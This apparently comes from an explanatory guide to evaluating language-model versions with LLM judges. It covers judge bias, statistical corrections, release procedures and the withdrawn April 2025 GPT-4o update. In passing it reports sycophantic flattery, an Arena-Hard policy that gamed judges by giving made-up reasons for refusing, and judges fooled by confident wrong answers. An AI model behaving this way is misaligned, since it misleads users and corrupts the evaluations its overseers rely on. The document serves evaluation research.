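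An objective check gives the best protection where it is accurate. When Zhou rewarded exact matches with the correct answer and changed nothing else, the judge's pass rate did not diverge from the true rate, and accuracy rose by 3 points. The computer-use results show that a check can also be too strict, so the team should have people review some of the answers it rejects. A check that is too slow or too narrow to use as the reward can still be part of the held-out evaluation. A program can test whether code runs or whether a cited page exists, and self-praise in an answer does not change the result.

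## Choosing between model versions by judge score

A judge that often fails to pick the best of four answers may still be able to tell which of two models is better, because most of its random errors cancel out over hundreds or thousands of prompts. The outcome then depends on something that a best-of-n audit doesn't measure:

apparent gain = true gain + judge's average error on the new version − judge's average error on the old version

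If the judge overrates the new version's style by 2 points on average but does not overrate the old version's, the apparent gain is 2 points too high. Using more prompts does not reduce this error.

Landesberg notes that global metrics can still be appropriate for comparing models over many prompts. But they are only a rough check, because a judge can have a good global correlation and still overrate one of the models.

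### How well judges rank whole models

In *JuStRank*, Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024) tested 48 scorers, which were eight reward models and 40 judges made by prompting ten language models in four ways each. The scorers rated 63 models' answers to 500 prompts, and the researchers compared the resulting rankings with people's votes on Chatbot Arena. The best scorer, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, had a Kendall's tau of 0.83, so it put about nine in ten pairs of models in the same order as people did. A reward model with only 8 billion parameters reached 0.82.

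Scorers with higher accuracy on RewardBench did not always rank models better, partly because errors fall unevenly on different models. Most scorers overrated Athene-70B, and many ranked it first. They underrated GPT-4-0613, which people ranked 27th but which had a median rank of 38 among the scorers. Some judges also exaggerated real differences between models. Where people preferred the stronger of two models about 80% of the time, Llama-3.1-405B as a judge tended to prefer it more than 90% of the time. Gera and colleagues call this decisiveness, and the more decisive scorers tended to rank models better.

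These rankings test judges on models of very different quality, while developers mostly use judges to compare versions that are close. Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025) point out this mismatch in *The Progress Illusion*. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, measured its effect on 18 models. Over all the models, strong judges had a Spearman correlation above 0.9 with the human ranking. The researchers then kept only pairs of models that were close together but that people could still clearly tell apart. In one test with GPT-4o as the judge, Kendall's tau fell by about 0.25 for models roughly 40 Chatbot Arena points apart. With a gap that size, people prefer the stronger model in about 56% of comparisons, and many new versions probably improve by less.

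How a team combines the scores can also matter. When Gao and colleagues averaged Llama-3.1-70B's scores on one prompt set, the Spearman correlation with the human ranking was 0.56. When they used the same scores to decide which model won on each prompt, it rose to 0.88. Weaker judges gave most answers nearly the same score, and counting wins preserved the small differences within each prompt. With GPT-4o on a harder prompt set, averaging did slightly better than counting wins. A team can calculate both the average and the win count from the same scores, and should be suspicious of a gain that appears in only one.

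### When a judge favours one group of models

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five judges compare answers from nine models in 4,000 Chatbot Arena conversations where a user had already voted. The nine models form 36 pairs. The last column shows how much more often each judge favoured Claude models than the voters did, in percentage points:

| Judge | Kappa with single votes | Kendall's tau with human ranking | Model pairs in the wrong order | Preference for Claude models |
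|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 | −11.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 | −10.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 | +7.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 | +10.1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 | +24.5 |

Flash-Lite and Haiku agreed poorly with individual votes but ranked the models almost as people did, because most of their disagreements averaged out. Luna's disagreements did not average out: it strongly favoured the three Claude models in the study, which people ranked last, and this was enough to distort its ranking. Luna ran with reasoning turned off, so another setting might have given a better result.

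Flash-Lite and Haiku also differed from the voters, but harmlessly, since they marked down models that people already ranked last. This may be the decisiveness that Gera and colleagues described. Flash-Lite also favoured Google's models, one of which people ranked first. This preference could give the wrong result if a team used Flash-Lite to compare a Google model with a slightly better rival.

More verdicts did not fix a biased judge. People's votes gave a statistically clear winner for 23 pairs of models. With only 25 verdicts per pair, Flash-Lite and Haiku reliably picked the same winner as people for 22 of them, while Luna still failed on 16 pairs with up to 100 verdicts per pair. Han and Kim conclude that the choice of judge matters more than the sample size, and suggest using a small set of human labels to choose the judge.

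### Picking the best of 20 checkpoints

Even an unbiased judge will overstate the quality of a version that a team picked for its high score. Suppose a team has 20 checkpoints whose true average quality varies with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The team measures each one with an independent, normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 1 point. Testing each checkpoint on 400 prompts would give an error of this size if the random part of each answer's score had a standard deviation of 20 points.

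The measured averages have a standard deviation of √(0.5² + 1²), or 1.12 points. The highest of 20 normal draws is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the checkpoint with the highest measured score appears to be about 2.1 points above the mean. But only 0.5² / (0.5² + 1²), or 20%, of the variance in the measurements comes from true quality, so that checkpoint's true quality is on average about 0.4 points above the mean. The checkpoint with the highest true quality would be about 0.9 points above the mean on average.

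Four times as many prompts would halve the error. The winner would then appear 1.3 points better than average and really be 0.7 points better. The team can also rescore the original winner on new prompts. Its expected lead is then the true 0.4 points, because the luck that helped it win does not carry over. But new prompts do not remove a judge's bias, such as a preference for long answers.

The problem grows when a team uses the same prompts for months. If the team tests 200 equally good versions on one set of prompts, the highest-scoring one will appear about 2.7 points better than average. Developers may also learn from the set without training on it, for example by rewriting a system prompt after reading the answers that scored badly. Scores on that set will then rise faster than quality does on other prompts.

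A second set of prompts kept for confirmation also becomes less reliable if the team tests another version on it each time one fails. If a version with no real gain has a 5% chance of passing the confirmation test, the chance that at least one of ten such versions passes is about 40%. The team should count how many versions it has tested on the confirmation set and replace the prompts regularly.

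### When the judge becomes more lenient

Suppose two versions of a model both answer half of all questions correctly, and the judge accepts 90% of right answers from either version. It accepts 20% of the old version's wrong answers but 35% of the new version's, which are more confident and better laid out. The pass rates are

old version: 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 55%

new version: 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.35 = 62.5%

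The new version appears to be 7.5 points better, although it is right no more often than the old one.

If the judge's error rates had been the same for both versions, a higher pass rate would have meant more right answers, provided the judge accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) shows that with three or more score levels, a judge that behaves the same way on both versions can still give the worse one a higher average. Suppose answers can be bad (0), adequate (1) or excellent (2), and the judge's only error is to rate every adequate answer excellent. A version that writes half excellent and half bad answers has a true average of 1.0, and the judge also gives it 1.0. A version that writes 90% adequate and 10% bad answers has a true average of 0.9, but the judge gives it 1.8.

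### Correcting for the judge's error rates

A team that knows the judge's error rates can work back from the pass rate to the share of right answers, as in the earlier examples. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

share right = (pass rate − acceptance rate for wrong answers) / J

where J, called Youden's index, is the acceptance rate for right answers minus the acceptance rate for wrong ones. For the old version, this gives (0.55 − 0.20) / 0.70, or 50%, which is correct. If the team uses the same error rates for the new version, it gets (0.625 − 0.20) / 0.70, or 60.7%. The correction has turned a false gain of 7.5 points into one of 10.7.

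In general, a rise in leniency that the team hasn't noticed raises the corrected estimate by

share of wrong answers × rise in their acceptance rate / J

With a weaker judge whose J is 0.3, the same rise of 15 points would produce a false gain of 25 points.

Lee and colleagues assume that the judge's error rates are the same on the labelled answers and on the answers under test. If they are, the correction still works when the share of right answers changes, which is its main advantage over other methods. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tests what happens when the error rates differ between models. Mistral Large judged biology answers from two small models, and J was 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B. In the worst cases, using the judge's error rates on one model for both models gave a confident estimate that the better model was worse.

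Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model version and checking whether the two values differ. The check needs many labels. In the example, with 100 right and 100 wrong answers from each version, the difference in J would have a margin of error of about 0.15. The real difference is also 0.15, so the team would miss it about half the time.

The correction also makes estimates less precise. Suppose the judge scores 2,000 of the old version's answers, and people label 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones to estimate the judge's error rates. The judge's pass rate has a margin of error of 2.2 points, but the corrected estimate has a margin of 7.7 points. Ignoring the judge and having people label 200 random answers would have given a margin of 6.9 points.

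Lee and colleagues calculate that the correction beats using the human labels alone only if the judge's accuracy is above about 85%, assuming that half the answers are right and the judge is equally accurate on right and wrong answers. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes was good enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on a different benchmark.

Prediction-powered inference makes better use of labels from the version under test. In the form that Fiedler uses,

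estimate = share right among labelled answers + λ × (pass rate on all answers − pass rate on labelled answers)

where λ depends on how well the judge predicts the labels. Suppose 52% of 200 randomly chosen answers are right, and the judge passes 58% of them but only 55% of all the answers. The sample was probably a little easier than average, so with λ at 0.64 the estimate falls to about 50%. The margin of error is 5.1 points, better than with either of the other two methods. The team must label answers from every version it compares, but in Fiedler's simulations the method remained reliable when the judge treated the two models differently.

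### Causal Judge Evaluation

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) proposes a similar method for numerical scores. The team labels some of the old version's answers and fits a rising curve that converts each judge score into the average label for that score. The conversion can also account for answer length. The team applies this conversion to the new version's scores and averages the resulting predictions. It then labels 50 to 200 of the new version's answers and tests whether the average difference between labels and predictions is zero. If it isn't, the team refits the curve on labels from the new version or makes no claim about that version's absolute quality.

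The test used 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts, with GPT-4.1-nano as the judge and GPT-5's scores as the reference labels, so the results measure agreement with GPT-5, not with people. The raw scores were useless for estimating absolute quality, because their 95% confidence intervals did not contain the true average in any of 50 repetitions. With the conversion, and with uncertainty in the curve included, about 95% of the intervals contained it.

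The improvement in ranking was much smaller. Raw scores put 90.9% of model pairs in the right order on average, the curve alone 91.8%, and the curve with answer length 94.4%. Four of the ten pairs included a model instructed to be unhelpful, which should be easy to recognise. Another pair compared a model with itself under a different random seed. Few of the benchmark's pairs therefore resemble the choices a developer has to make.

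The final test caught the unhelpful model and passed the other three new versions. The curve had overestimated the unhelpful model's quality by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. Landesberg and Narayan also found that GPT-4o-mini overrated its own programs by 0.065. A smaller bias could easily pass the test. If the differences between labels and predictions have a standard deviation of 0.2, 100 labels give a margin of error of about 0.04, which may be larger than the gain the team hopes to confirm.

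Without new labels, the curve can be wrong even if the judge's error rates never change. In the earlier example, 82% of the old version's answers that the judge accepts are right, as are 11% of those it rejects. Suppose a new version is right 70% of the time and the judge's error rates stay the same. The judge then accepts 69% of the new version's answers, and the old conversion gives 0.69 × 0.82 + 0.31 × 0.11, or about 60%, which shows a gain of about 10 points when the real gain is 20.

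Landesberg and Narayan found the same weakness when they compared the two methods on 9,999 pairs of answers. When the labelled sample and the test set had the same mix, their method's confidence intervals were nine times narrower than those from error-rate correction. When wins made up 30% of the labelled sample but the true share was about 51%, their estimate was 14 points too low, while error-rate correction stayed nearly unbiased. A new version can change what either method relies on, so both need fresh labels for every version.

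### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew for sycophancy had passed most of the company's checks. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update combined a new reward based on users' ratings with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic.

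OpenAI's update did well in offline evaluations and a small A/B test, and the only evidence against it was the unease of some expert testers. Some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style, and none explicitly named sycophancy. OpenAI released the update and later called that decision "the wrong call".

The A/B test was not independent of the training, because one of its measures, thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, was also the source of the new reward. If users rate flattery highly, training on their ratings produces a more flattering model, and a test that counts the same kind of rating will favour it. The test could show that people liked the answers at the time, but not whether the model was validating their doubts or encouraging impulsive decisions.

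The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and it changed the system prompt that night to limit the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then changed its release process. It said that behaviour problems, such as deception or unreliability, could now block a release even if the A/B results were good and the only evidence of a problem was testers' impressions. It began adding sycophancy tests to its deployment checks, promised to give hands-on testing more weight, and planned an optional early test phase for some releases. It also said it would announce even small updates and their known limitations.

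### A release procedure

A team with 20 candidate versions can use its everyday prompt set and judge to narrow them to two or three finalists. It should then run the finalists and the current version on recent real-world prompts that nobody has used for tuning. The finalists should be complete release candidates, because changes that work separately can interact. Before looking at any results, the team should write down how large a gain it requires and which problems would stop the release.

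A second evaluator from another model family should score the same answers. If the two disagree about which version is better, the team should find out why before going further. Agreement is weaker evidence, because evaluators can share errors. In the study by Han and Kim, the two best judges each matched people's conclusions on 22 of 23 pairs, and both were wrong about the same pair. A model trained against one judge can also get undeservedly high scores from other evaluators, as happened on Arena-Hard with the policy that gave made-up reasons for refusing.

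People should then compare each finalist's answers with the current version's, without knowing which version wrote which answer. About 400 comparisons, each on a different prompt, give a margin of error of 5 percentage points. That is enough to confirm a preference of 55% for the new version, but confirming a preference of 52% would take about 2,400 comparisons. If raters also score each answer separately, the team can use the same sample to check whether the judge overrates one version relative to the other.

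Expert testers should also have longer conversations with the finalists, and the team should test separately for faults that an average score can hide, such as sycophancy or unnecessary refusals. A version that passes can go to a small share of users first, with at least one measure of success that was not used in its training. The team should keep the old version ready to restore. After using the fresh prompts to make a decision, the team can add them to the everyday set and collect new ones for the next release.
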